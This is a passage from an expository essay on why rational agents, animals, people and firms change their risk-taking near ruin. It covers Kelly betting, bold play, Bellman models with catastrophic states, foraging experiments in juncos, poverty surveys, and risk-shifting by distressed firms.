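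"Ruin" in this model means that wealth shrinks towards zero over many bad periods, since no single period can wipe the investor out. The results also assume that the investor can't change its plan as its wealth changes, except by the initial split. Capping utility does not remove the influence of rare histories, because the same method applies to bounded functions. The investor also can't check its reasoning against experience, so it has to estimate the chance of 22 crashes from a model. If crashes cluster and the model treats periods as independent, that estimate will be far too low.

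Eden and colleagues do not claim that anyone should choose this way. They leave open whether it is rational to maximise expected utility over very long horizons.

### Survival as a reason for caution

Every agent does have the same reason for caution if the 51% game never ends and the agent must stake the same fraction of its wealth on every bet. With probability one, its wealth grows without limit if that fraction is below the critical one, and tends to zero if it is above. Even an agent with linear utility should prefer unlimited growth, just as it should refuse to play the Devil's game for ever.

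This reason doesn't single out the Kelly stake, because stakes of 1%, 2% and 3% all lead to unlimited wealth. It also no longer applies if the game has a last bet, however distant. With ten million bets to go, the agent with γ = 0.4 still maximises expected utility by staking 5% each time, although its median final wealth is then effectively zero. Anyone who calls this a mistake must reject either the agent's utility function or the rule of maximising expected utility.

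Breiman's theorem helps explain why, after a long time, most of the money may belong to people who bet roughly as Kelly advised. Bolder bettors have mostly lost their money, and more timid ones have fallen behind. But an agent that cares about average wealth can accept this account of who is likely to be rich without changing its stake.

Ruin also ends an agent's betting, but in the 51% game this gives a linear agent no reason to hold back. If the agent will stake everything on each of N later bets, a dollar now is worth 1.02^N dollars on average, and two dollars are worth twice as much. The later bets therefore multiply the gain from winning now and the loss from losing now by the same factor. This depends on the agent's opportunities growing in proportion to its wealth. An agent that receives a fixed income for as long as it stays solvent would lose all of that income if it went broke,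 but would not double it by doubling its wealth, so it can have good reason to refuse a favourable all-or-nothing bet even if its utility is linear.

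## Why does the best amount of risk change near ruin?

An agent can have reason to refuse favourable bets even if its utility is linear, because going broke would end its future income. The same agent should accept a terrible bet if refusing would bankrupt it anyway. Both choices result from its financial position.

### What a bet puts at stake

Suppose an agent has wealth w and, if it survives the present choice, can expect to gain a further C from later ones. C is its continuation value. A bet wins g with probability p and otherwise ruins the agent, which then loses both w and C. Refusing is worth w + C and accepting is worth p(w + C + g), so the agent should accept if

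p > (w + C) / (w + C + g)

Suppose w and g are both 1 and the chance of winning is 90%. With C = 5, the agent needs a chance above 6/7, or 85.7%, so it accepts. With C = 10, it needs a chance above 11/12, or 91.7%, so it refuses. An observer who knew nothing about its later choices would think it had become more risk-averse.

The rule assumes that refusing is safe. If an agent that refuses survives only with probability s, it should accept when p(w + C + g) is greater than s(w + C), so the minimum chance of winning it needs is proportional to s.

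| Continuation value C (w = g = 1) | Chance needed if refusing is safe | If refusing carries a 10% risk of ruin | If refusing means certain ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | Any |
| 5 | 85.7% | 77.1% | Any |
| 10 | 91.7% | 82.5% | Any |
| 100 | 99.0% | 89.1% | Any |

Even a small risk of ruin from refusing a bet can change the decision. The agent with C = 10 turns down the 90% bet when refusing is safe, but takes it when refusing carries a 2% risk of ruin. When refusing means certain ruin, a valuable future no longer makes the agent cautious, and it accepts a bet with a one-in-a-million chance of survival.

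The Devil can still tempt an agent that has a continuation value, because the agent's utility is unbounded and he can always raise the prize. The agent accepts once g exceeds (w + C)(1 − p)/p. This threshold is higher than it would be without a continuation value. With C = 10, a prize of 1.23 is enough at a 90% chance of winning, and a prize of 0.012 is enough at the Devil's 99.9% chance.

The rule also treats C as a fixed sum. If the agent's later opportunities grow in proportion to its wealth, as in the 51% game, the agent needs the same chance as if C were zero.

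### Bold and timid play

A gambler who needs a particular sum, and has no use for less, gains nothing by refusing to bet. Norton's roulette player hoped to turn 50 dollars into 100 by betting on red, which wins 18 times in 38. A single 50-dollar bet therefore succeeds 47.4% of the time, while betting one dollar at a time succeeds about 0.5% of the time.

In 1965 Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when the chance of winning an even-money bet is one half or less, no strategy gives a gambler a better chance of reaching a target before going broke than bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* works through the proof. The main step is to show that a strategy is optimal if a gambler can never improve their chances by making one different bet and then returning to it. Bold play meets this condition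 at those odds.

The size of the difference depends on how much money the player stakes in total, because the casino keeps an average of 5.3 cents of every dollar staked. The player finishes with either 100 dollars or nothing, so the chance of success in per cent equals the expected final fortune in dollars. The bold player stakes 50 dollars once and loses 2.63 on average, which leaves an expected fortune of 47.37. The player who bets a dollar at a time stakes an average of about 940 dollars before the game ends and loses about 49.49 on average, which leaves 0.51.

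Other strategies sometimes do as well as bold play. A player with 30 dollars could stake all of it, or could stake 20 and, after a win, stake all 50. Siegrist shows that either plan can be part of an optimal strategy, and each gives about a 27% chance of reaching 100. The player needs to take large risks at some point, but not necessarily the largest one available now.

A limit on stakes can make the boldest bet a mistake. Suppose a player has 49 dollars, wants to reach 100, and can bet at most 30 at a time. If the player stakes 30 and loses, three wins in a row lead from 19 to 38, 68 and 98, just short of the target. If the player stakes 29 and loses, three wins lead from 20 to 40, 70 and 100. The smaller stake is therefore better when the chance of winning each bet is small enough. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, proves that if the limit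 is an irrational fraction of the target, bold play is not optimal at any odds below even.

Gamblers at a disadvantage can also do better with riskier payoffs. Whelan considers a gambler who loses 1% of each stake on average, always stakes 1% of the initial fortune, and stops after tripling that fortune. The chance of ruin is 98% at even money, 91% when a win pays twice the stake, and 71% when it pays twenty times the stake.

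When the odds favour the gambler, small bets give the best chance of reaching a target. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, consider a gambler who wins 60% of even-money bets and wants to turn 100 dollars into 200. Staking everything succeeds 60% of the time. Betting one dollar at a time almost always succeeds, but takes about 500 bets on average. Staking roughly a tenth of current wealth succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 bets. Dubins (1998), in *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities*, shows that betting the minimum also maximises the chance of success when the odds vary with the gambler's fortune, as long as the odds never fall below even.

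A deadline makes large bets attractive again. Ekhad and Zeilberger imagine a gambler who must repay a loan shark within a fixed number of rounds or be killed. They work backwards from the last round to find the stake at each fortune that gives the best chance of survival. With 100 dollars, a target of 200 and only one or two rounds left, the gambler should stake everything, for a 60% chance. With three rounds left, the best opening stake is 50 dollars, which raises the chance to 64.8%. The best stake changes only because of the time left, since the odds on each bet and the gambler's wish to survive stay the same.

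### Money coming in and money going out

The gambler's fortune does not change between bets. A business or household usually also has income or expenses, which determine how its wealth changes if it takes no risk.

In *Firm Behaviour under the Threat of Liquidation*, Milne and Robertson (1994) model a firm that earns money on average but has good and bad periods. It can't raise new capital, and it loses all its future revenue if its cash runs out. Its shareholders value each unit of dividends equally but prefer to receive dividends sooner. The firm's best policy is to keep all its cash up to a certain level and pay out anything above it.

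Suppose the firm earns one unit a year on average, with a standard deviation of two, its cash earns no interest, and its shareholders discount the future at 5% a year. In the model, it should hold about 8.4 units before paying any dividends. The Arrow–Pratt formula, applied to the firm's value, gives a local absolute risk aversion of 0.5 just before liquidation, 0.25 when the firm holds half of the 8.4 units, and zero when it holds all of them. The firm is most cautious when it is closest to ruin, because that is when another unit of cash does most to protect its future.

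A retiree who lives off savings is in the opposite position. Bayraktar and Young, in *Minimizing the Lifetime Shortfall or Shortfall at Death*, consider someone who spends a fixed amount each year and wants to minimize the chance of running out of money before death. If savings earn interest at rate r and the retiree spends c a year, wealth of c/r earns enough interest to live on forever. Below that level, the best amount to hold in shares is a fixed multiple of the gap between c/r and current wealth, so it grows as the retiree gets poorer.

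For example, suppose the retiree spends 20,000 dollars a year, savings earn 2%, and shares return 6% on average with a volatility of 20%. The retiree has a constant risk of death and can expect to live another 25 years. A million dollars would be safe, because the interest would cover the spending. With 900,000, the retiree should hold about 41,000 in shares, and with 500,000 about 207,000. With 200,000, the retiree should hold about 331,000 in shares, which requires borrowing. Even then, the chance of running out of money before death is about 47%.

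Bayraktar and Young think most poor people would not borrow to buy shares, and that no credible adviser would tell them to. They hoped to reduce the borrowing by penalising large shortfalls more than small ones. But minimising the expected size of the worst shortfall during life led to exactly the same investments, and minimising the expected shortfall at death led to more borrowing. They eliminated the borrowing only when they added a constraint that prohibited it.

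The two models lead to opposite advice because a cautious firm can expect its cash to recover, while a cautious retiree with too little money will run out unless they die first.

### Caution and desperation in one model

Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, produces both attitudes with a single rule. The title refers to Markov decision processes, in which an agent's next position depends only on its present position and its action. The agent has x units and loses the game if x falls to zero or below. In each period, it can take a safe action, which changes x by a fixed amount k, or a risky one, which adds a with probability p and otherwise subtracts b. The value of a position satisfies the Bellman equation

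V(x) = max { k + βV(x + k), p[a + βV(x + a)] + (1 − p)[−b + βV(x − b)] }

The agent takes the action with the higher sum of immediate payoff and discounted future value. The discount factor β is the present worth of one unit of value next period, and a fixed penalty determines V at and below zero. The agent counts gains and losses at face value, so it has no built-in aversion to risk. The table shows Chen's two main examples, both with β = 0.95.

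| | Growing prospects | Declining prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | 65% chance of +24, otherwise −30 | 40% chance of +30, otherwise −50 |
| Average result of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Penalty for catastrophe | 100 | 100,000 |
| Action with the better immediate payoff | Risky | Safe |
| Best action near catastrophe | Safe in the nearest 30 states | Risky in the nearest 16 states |

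When prospects are growing, an agent with 30 units or fewer could not survive losing the gamble, so it plays safe until it has more than 30, giving up an average of 4.1 units a period. When prospects are declining, an agent with 16 units or fewer would reach catastrophe by playing safe, so it gambles. With more than 16 units, it would survive at least one more period by playing safe, so it goes back to the safe action.

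Chen solved the equation for 495 combinations of settings. The best policy near catastrophe was to play safe in growing environments and to gamble in all 69 declining ones. A program that learned by trial and error, without being given the rules, arrived at the same pattern. Chen concludes that caution or desperation can appear in learning systems without designers programming it.

Growing prospects can make an agent play safe near ruin without making it averse to every gamble there. Suppose that in the growing environment the agent has 20 units and someone offers it a fair coin toss for 5 units that doesn't use up a period. The agent should accept. A win would let it take the lucrative gamble five periods sooner, and because of discounting it gains more from this than it would lose from a five-period delay. By contrast, Milne and Robertson's firm would pay to avoid a small fair gamble at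 the same stage.

### The loss-sensitivity plateau

Chen also measures how the future value lost through a bad result compares with the future value gained through a good one:

λ(x) = [V(x) − V(x − b)] / [V(x + a) − V(x)]

When prospects are growing, this ratio is highest near the edge of the safe zone and then levels off as x increases. To find the plateau, let u be the amount by which the threat of catastrophe lowers the agent's value. Far from catastrophe, the agent always gambles. Each win multiplies u by some number z below one, and each loss multiplies it by z⁻ʳ, where r = b/a. Since u must equal its own discounted average one period later,

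β[pz + (1 − p)z⁻ʳ] = 1

and the plateau is

λ̄ = (z⁻ʳ − 1) / (1 − z)

In the growing example, z is about 0.60 and the plateau is 2.23. Unequal payoffs have little effect on the plateau, which would still be 2.14 if wins and losses were the same size.

Without discounting, equal payoffs would give a plateau of p/(1 − p), or 1.86 here. This is the same ratio as in the classical gambler's ruin, where losing one unit raises the chance of ruin p/(1 − p) times as much as winning one lowers it. Discounting therefore raises a plateau that would exist without it. The penalty for catastrophe has no effect, because it multiplies u by the same factor everywhere and cancels out.

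The plateau of 2.23 is close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people's loss aversion, but Chen warns against treating the two as the same quantity. The ratio leaves out immediate payoffs, which is a good reason to keep them separate. When the agent has 500 units, the threat of catastrophe lowers its value by less than a hundredth of a unit, while the gamble immediately wins 24 or loses 30. Once these payoffs are included, the agent treats a unit lost and a unit gained almost equally, and it takes the gamble every time despite a loss sensitivity above two.

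### How much depends on discounting and the penalty?

The two examples use very different penalties, and the agent's behaviour near catastrophe depends on them. If catastrophe in the growing environment carries no penalty beyond the loss of later gains, an agent with 20 units should gamble. Playing safe would take 11 periods to bring it above 30 units, and at a discount factor of 0.95, that delay reduces the value of later gains too much. If the penalty is 50, half of Chen's figure, the agent plays safe again.

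A more patient agent would play safe even without a penalty. From 20 units, it can reach 44 in one period by winning the gamble, or with certainty after 24 safe periods. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching 44 by the safe route keeps 79% of its value. The gamble offers only a 65% chance, worth 64% after one period's discounting. The safe route also yields one unit per period along the way, more than the gamble's average immediate gain. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting 24 periods would preserve only 29% of the value.

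When prospects are declining, a more patient agent has less reason to gamble. The agent loses at least 16 units on average in every period it survives, and the only benefit of surviving is to postpone the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.95, postponing a penalty of D by one period saves 0.05D, so delay can be worthwhile only if D is above 16/0.05, or 320. With a penalty of 100, the agent plays safe in the last 16 states because it does better to reach ruin sooner. It still plays safe there with a penalty of 350, but it gambles with a penalty of 400. With a discount factor of 0.99, delay can't be worthwhile unless the penalty is above 1,600.

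Chen's penalty of 100,000 is far above these levels, so the declining example does not show that every agent should gamble when its prospects are poor. In this model, catastrophe eventually comes whatever the agent does, and a win only delays it. If an agent could escape its decline by winning, as the gambler could by repaying the loan shark, desperate bets would make sense even without discounting. The retiree's case is in between, since delaying ruin may be enough to avoid it altogether.

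### A threshold lowers the Kelly stake

Investors often face a lower limit on their wealth that is above zero, such as the level at which a broker closes their account. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies how such a limit affects the best stake in repeated favourable bets. The investor in the paper maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, so it is already risk-averse about money, unlike Chen's agent. It chooses one fraction of its wealth in advance and stakes that fraction every time. If its wealth reaches a threshold L, betting stops and it keeps a sum S smaller than L.

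Let P be the chance of reaching the threshold, R the average amount of betting time lost by reaching it, and m the growth rate of log wealth while betting continues. If wealth changes continuously, the threshold reduces the expected logarithm of final wealth by

P ln(L/S) + mR

The first term is the loss from dropping from L to S, and the second is the growth the investor misses. Both P and R increase with the stake. Because m is highest at the Kelly stake, staking slightly less gives up almost no growth but makes the investor safer. The best stake is therefore always below the Kelly stake if wealth can reach the threshold in the time available.

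For even-money bets with a 55% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 10% of wealth. Over a very long horizon, the best fixed stake is about 6.8% for an investor who starts with 2.7 times the threshold, and 8.3% for one who starts with 7.4 times. The gap between the best stake and the Kelly stake shrinks quickly as starting wealth increases.

The best stake also depends on the number of bets. If S is far below L, adding more bets at first lowers the best stake, because the investor has more chances to hit the threshold. Over longer horizons the best stake rises again, because the investor can drop to S only once while growth continues to add up. In the long run the best stake no longer depends on S, but it remains below the Kelly stake because reaching the threshold ends all future growth.

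The result can reverse when wealth moves in jumps. Suppose the threshold L is 100 dollars, S is 90, and an investor with 105 stakes about 22% of its wealth. A loss would reduce that wealth to about 82, but under the rules the investor keeps 90. The investor gets all of any win and avoids part of the loss, rather like the owners of a limited liability company. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best stake can exceed the Kelly stake only if a loss can take wealth below S. In their calculations, the best stake exceeded the Kelly stake close to the threshold, with S at 90%, 95% or 99% of L.

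The investor's inability to change its stake is a serious restriction. If it could bet any amount and adjust its bets, it could stake 10% of the amount by which its wealth exceeded the threshold. With 105 dollars, which is 5 dollars above the threshold, it would stake 50 cents. It would then never reach the threshold, and its surplus would grow at the full Kelly rate. A good adjustable strategy can therefore involve staking much less than the best fixed stake near the threshold and almost the full Kelly stake far above it.

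### Position or preference?

An observer who doesn't know about the threshold will mistake its effect on these stakes for differences in risk aversion. The observer can infer γ from a stake by reversing the earlier formula for the best stake under constant relative risk aversion. In the 55% game, a stake of 10% gives γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. A stake of 8.3% gives about 1.2, and one of 6.8% gives about 1.5. The investor that stakes 50 cents out of 105 dollars would appear to have a γ of about 21. All these investors have logarithmic utility and face the same odds, and they differ only in their distance from the threshold and their freedom to adjust.

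Zhang and colleagues claim that an observer who sees only a low stake can't work out how much of the investor's caution comes from its utility function and how much from its position. They do not conclude that risk preferences are unreal. Their investor maximises expected utility, and its logarithmic utility is one reason it doesn't stake everything.

For a single bet, the distinction does not affect what the agent should do. Once the agent has worked out the value of every position it might reach, it can treat those values as utilities and choose the bet with the highest average. Two agents with different utility functions and different futures can then make the same choice.

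An agent may refuse a bet because ruin would end its later choices or because its utility is concave, and changing its future can distinguish the two. Suppose two agents have one unit of wealth each, and both refuse a bet with a 60% chance of winning another unit and a 40% chance of ruin. The first has linear utility and a continuation value of 10, which it would lose if ruined, so it would need a 91.7% chance of winning. The second has square-root utility and no later choices. It values the bet at 0.6 × √2, or 0.85, which is less than the 1 it gets by refusing. If the first agent learns that it will have no later choices either, it needs only a 50% chance of winning and accepts, while the second still refuses.

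This test works only if the observer can change what the agent expects. An agent that doubts the announcement will still believe it has ten units to gain later, so it will keep refusing and look exactly like an agent with a built-in aversion to risk.

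## Do animals, people and firms take more risk near ruin?

Biologists can directly worsen an animal's prospects, by feeding it less or cooling its cage, and see whether it takes more risks. Economists who study people and firms mostly have to rely on small-stakes experiments, surveys and company accounts, and their results are harder to interpret.

### A small bird in winter

A small bird can't feed at night, so by dusk it must have stored enough energy to last until morning. Suppose it can choose between two sources of food with the same average yield, one constant and one variable. Under the energy-budget rule, which the biologist David Stephens formalised in 1981, it should take the constant food if that will see it through the night and gamble on the variable food if it won't. If reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird needs R,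 then

chance of survival = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger spread lowers this chance when μ is above R and raises it when μ is below. The bird is in the same position as a gambler with a deadline and a target.

Caraco, Martindale and Whittam (1980) were the first to test this idea. They let yellow-eyed juncos, small North American sparrows, choose between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that gave varying numbers with the same average. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, the birds' choices fitted a concave utility curve when they had plenty of energy and a convex one when they were short of it.

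Caraco (1981) reported a follow-up with four dark-eyed juncos in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*. He calculated that each bird needed 602 more seeds between 9 a.m., when he took its food away, and lights-out at 5:30 p.m. He varied how long each bird went without food and how fast he then fed it. Each experiment had 24 training visits and 25 free choices, and he counted a preference if the bird chose one dish at least 18 times.

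| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Seeds by lights-out | Preferred constant food | No preference | Preferred variable food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The switch is striking, but four birds are a small sample, however many experiments each took part in, and the method had a flaw. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, point out that Caraco made the birds wait longer after a larger reward, to keep their hourly intake fixed. The variable dish therefore also had variable delays, which animals almost always prefer to constant ones. Fixing the intake also meant that a lucky run at the variable dish could not bring a hungry junco any closer to 602 seeds, so if the birds were following a rule for surviving the night, it could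 not have helped them in these experiments.

In 1990, Caraco and colleagues responded to the criticism about delays by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between getting four seeds every time and an even chance of getting one or seven. They preferred the four seeds at 19°C but the gamble at 1°C, when they burned more energy to keep warm.

### How well has the rule held up?

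Later experiments have mostly gone against the prediction that animals seek risk when they are short of food. Kacelnik and Bateson found 19 studies that changed an animal's energy budget and offered it variable amounts of food. Fourteen reported some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight reported a complete switch from avoiding risk to seeking it. When studies varied the delay before food arrived, none found a convincing shift. Kacelnik and Bateson also suspected that the true success rate was lower, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish.

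When Kacelnik and El Mouden returned to the question in 2013, only 10 of 35 studies with variable amounts had found the predicted switch, as Houston and Rosenström (2023) report in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*. The share of failures had grown over time. Kacelnik and El Mouden concluded that even the early successes should have been surprising, because the model assumes that a bird knows the probabilities, but real birds have to learn them from a few dozen visits.

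They prefer an explanation based on perception. Under Weber's law, an animal's error in judging a quantity grows in proportion to the quantity, so it remembers small rewards more precisely than large ones. Its memories of a variable feeder then fall below the average more often than above it, which makes the constant feeder look better. For delays, where less is better, the same bias favours the variable option. This accounts for the most common pattern in the data without assuming a risk of starvation. It does not account for animals that prefer variable amounts of food. Houston and Rosenström list more than a dozen reports of this, in species that include pigeons, rats and rhesus macaques.

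Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, defend a gradual version of the rule. Suppose a bird needs 100 units of energy and the variable food has a standard deviation of 33. If the bird expects 110 units, gambling on the variable food cuts its chance of survival from 100% to 62%. If it expects 150, the chance falls only to about 93%, and at 230 the gamble makes almost no difference. A bird that expects less than it needs improves its chance by gambling, by 38 percentage points if it expects 90 units but by less than 7 if it expects 50. Natural selection should therefore produce strong preferences only near the threshold. They add that the cases where the rule fails tend to involve larger species, which can survive a night without food.

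Their version fits the evidence better, partly because it rules out fewer results. Far from the threshold, it is consistent with caution, indifference or gambling, so an experiment can count against it only if the experimenters know how close to starvation their animals are.

Houston and Rosenström suggest a sharper test based on the order of an animal's choices. Under the energy-budget rule, an animal gambles because it is short of energy. A loss leaves it even shorter, so it should always gamble again. Rats, monkeys and people often do the opposite, repeating a risky choice after a win and abandoning it after a loss.

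A recent study, *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, gives the rule only partial support. When the next patch was close by, rats spent less time in patches with variable rewards than in patches with constant rewards. When the next patch took longer to reach, which made food scarcer overall, they treated the two kinds alike, so scarcity made them less cautious but not risk-seeking.

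### People who are short of money

Poor people might avoid risk because they can't afford a loss, or seek it because they have little left to lose. There is evidence for both. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) cites a sample of 17,000 Swedes in which those with fewer resources put less of their savings into shares. It also cites figures for American state lotteries showing that adults in the poorest 1% of zip codes spend about $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%.

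A threshold could explain both findings if people who can just meet their basic needs protect what they have, and people below that level gamble to get back to it. In laboratory games that pay players only if they reach a minimum number of points, students and online volunteers tend to play safe above the minimum and gamble below it. These games show that people can respond to a threshold set for them, but not that they face one in their own lives.

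de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, looked for one in monthly surveys of 232 French and 240 British adults over a year. Each survey asked people to choose between a 50% chance of 800 euros and a sure amount, which rose from 100 to 700 euros. Someone 100 euros short of the rent should take a sure 100, while someone 600 short should prefer the gamble to a sure 500. Most people were cautious, and on average they chose the gamble in 2.3 of the seven cases, where a risk-neutral person would choose it in three or four.

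De Courson and colleagues found the predicted V-shape when they measured resources by how much people feared destitution or losing their home or job. Risk taking fell as people felt less secure, then rose among the least secure. The V-shape did not appear when they used household income relative to unavoidable costs, perhaps because income failed to cover these costs in only 1.6% of cases, which leaves few people below any objective threshold. Risk taking also varied more among people with fewer resources, as the theory predicts if some of them are just above their threshold and others just below. But the gambles were hypothetical, and people who feel insecure may differ from others in ways unrelated to a threshold.

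Studies can avoid that last problem by using timing to compare people in similar circumstances. De Courson and colleagues cite a study of Americans over 50 in which those who depended heavily on social security were willing to take more risk the day before their payment arrived than at other times.

### Going broke on a favourable coin

People can also go broke when nothing forces them to gamble. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people 25 dollars each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that they were told landed heads 60% of the time. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms. They could bet any part of their balance on either side and keep what they had at the end, up to 250 dollars, a limit they would learn about only if they came near it.

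The Kelly stake for this coin is 20% of the balance. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, anyone who steadily staked between 10% and 20% on heads had about a 95% chance of reaching the limit. Only 21% of the subjects reached it. A third finished with less than they started with, and 28% went bust, which Haghani and Dewey defined as ending with less than two dollars. Five of the 61 subjects had heard of Kelly's rule, and one of them had only broken even after about 100 flips.

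The subjects' main problem was erratic bet sizes, rather than timidity or steady overbetting. Their average stake was 15% of the balance, but they swung between very small and very large bets, and 18 of them staked everything on a single flip. Losing a gift of 25 dollars is hardly ruin, so a subject might reasonably have been bold. But reaching the limit by doubling up from 25 dollars takes four wins in a row, which has a 13% chance.

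No attitude to risk can justify the bets on tails. Two thirds of the subjects bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. A bet on heads pays the same amount and wins more often, so anyone who believes the coin is biased and prefers more money to less should choose heads. Of the subjects who were asked afterwards and answered, 75% said they believed the coin was biased.

Quite a few subjects thought it best to raise their stakes after losing, which resembles desperation. The game didn't reward this, since they had no debt to repay and no minimum to reach, and a smaller balance was a reason to bet less.

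### Trying to break even

Losses can change people's choices even when the losses leave them nowhere near ruin. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson (1990) asked students whether they would gamble after winning or losing money. After winning 30 dollars, about 70% accepted an even chance of winning or losing 9 dollars. After losing 30 dollars, only about 40% did, so people were more cautious after a loss than after a win. But when those who had lost 30 dollars could choose between a sure 10 dollars and a one-in-three chance of 30, about 60% took the gamble. The two options have the same average payoff, but only the gamble could recover the whole loss.

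Contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* play for much larger sums. Each contestant owns one of 26 sealed cases holding cash prizes and opens the others over several rounds. After each round, a "banker" offers a sure amount for the contestant's case. Post and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, studied 151 contestants from the Dutch, German and American versions. Contestants who had just lost their chance at the large prizes were less risk-averse than those whose luck had been average, and so were those who had been unusually lucky. One Dutch contestant, who had begun with a chance at millions, was left with two cases worth 10 and 10,000 euros. He refused 6,000 euros for certain, which was more than the average of the two, and won 10 euros.

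A survival model does not explain this choice, because the contestant was no poorer than when he walked into the studio. He had lost only the chance of a larger prize. Post and colleagues favour theories such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point that may not yet have adjusted to recent events. Someone who still feels entitled to a large prize sees 6,000 euros as a loss and gambles to avoid it.

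Other studies found that people take less risk after losing, and *The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) offers a way to reconcile the results. Participants could stake up to two dollars in each of four rounds on a lottery with a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake. Some settled up after the third round, physically handing over any money they had lost. The others settled up only at the end. Among people who had lost, those who had not yet paid staked more in the fourth round, while those who had paid staked less.

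Both groups had the same wealth and faced the same lottery, so distance from ruin can't explain the difference. Imas proposes that handing over the money closes a mental account. While the account is open, a win can still cancel the loss, so people take more risk to get one.

### Gambling for resurrection

A firm's owners, unlike a bird or a retiree, can have a reason to gamble because someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a company has assets of 90 and owes 100. If it takes no risk, its creditors get 90 and its owners get nothing. Limited liability means that the owners can't lose more than they have invested. Now suppose the company can take on a project that turns the assets into 150 with a 20% chance and into 50 otherwise. The project lowers the expected value of the assets from 90 to 70, but it raises the owners' expected share from nothing to 10 while the creditors' falls from 90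 to 60. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, or risk-shifting.

Assaf Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, tested the idea on 40 years of data from American companies. A healthy firm usually invests less when markets are volatile, because it does better to wait until the uncertainty clears. Eisdorfer found that firms close to bankruptcy invested more as volatility rose. Their investments also created less value when volatility was high, as one would expect if owners were choosing projects for the spread of possible returns rather than the average return.

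Erik Gilje (2016) found the opposite in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, which studied oil and gas companies. These companies can drill exploratory wells in unproven areas, which often find nothing, or safer development wells near known deposits. As they came closer to financial distress, they moved away from exploratory drilling. This shift was largest among companies with bank loans or debts due soon.

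Gilje's evidence is more direct than Eisdorfer's because Gilje observes how risky projects are, while Eisdorfer infers it from how much firms spend and when. But Gilje's evidence comes from a single industry, in which lenders may be able to watch closely what a borrower drills.

The two results need not conflict, because "distressed" covers firms in different positions. In the example above, suppose the business would be worth a further 60 to its owners if it survived, and the creditors might agree to wait for their money unless the owners gamble and lose. The risky project is then worth 22 to the owners (a 20% chance of 110), and playing safe is worth more if the creditors are at least 37% likely to wait. Owners therefore have more reason to gamble when their creditors are unlikely to wait. Managers may be more cautious than owners, since they can lose their jobs in a bankruptcy.

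### From behaviour to rationality

A survival model could match behaviour perfectly without showing that the behaviour was rational. Houston and Rosenström, following Kacelnik, distinguish two standards of rationality. An animal is economically rational if it maximises some utility function, and biologically rational if it maximises its reproductive value, meaning its expected contribution to later generations. Any animal that meets the biological standard also meets the economic one, but the reverse is not true. A person who runs into a fire to save a stranger may fail the biological standard without being mistaken about what they want. The juncos' choices are evidence about what natural selection favours in small birds, and a person with other aims has no reason to copy them.

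Rufous hummingbirds prefer a moderately variable source of food to both a constant and a highly variable one. A single survival threshold does not explain this, but a model with two thresholds, one for survival and one for breeding, does. In that model, moderate variation keeps the bird alive and sometimes gives it enough energy to breed, while greater variation puts its life at risk. This may well be right, but a theorist who can add thresholds after seeing the results can explain many patterns in terms of survival, including ones that arise from poor memory.

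It is a mistake to call a choice irrational without knowing how much the chooser already has. In one experiment, two groups of grey jays faced the same choice between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins deeper inside another, where the danger presumably seemed greater. The groups chose differently depending on the options they had met earlier, which the experimenters took as a sign of bias. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* offers a simpler explanation. One group had already collected about 62 raisins and the other about 25, so the birds with smaller stores may have had more to gain from going deeper.

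People's failure to follow a rule does not refute it either. Most of Haghani and Dewey's subjects did not bet a steady share of their balance, but they had the same goal as someone who did, and would have reached it far more often by betting that way. Haghani and Dewey thought their subjects would play better a second time, after discussing betting strategies. If people change their behaviour once they understand a rule, their earlier choices are poor evidence against it.

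Experiments can still weaken a philosophical argument that relies on what people find reasonable. Many people feel that someone who has lost heavily is entitled to take a chance on winning the money back. If Imas is right, the urge to do so depends on whether the money has changed hands yet, which no theory of rational choice should treat as relevant.

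## Should a risk attitude that shifts near catastrophe decide which strategy to follow?

Imas's gamblers changed their stakes for a reason unrelated to what they could still win. Milne and Robertson's firm also changes how much risk it takes as its cash runs down, but it does so to protect its future revenue. An agent that behaves differently near catastrophe may, like the firm, have compared whole plans and found that the best one involves caution at that point. Or it may be following a rule about its present position, such as "never bet with less than 70 units", regardless of the rest of its plan.

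### Plans and rules

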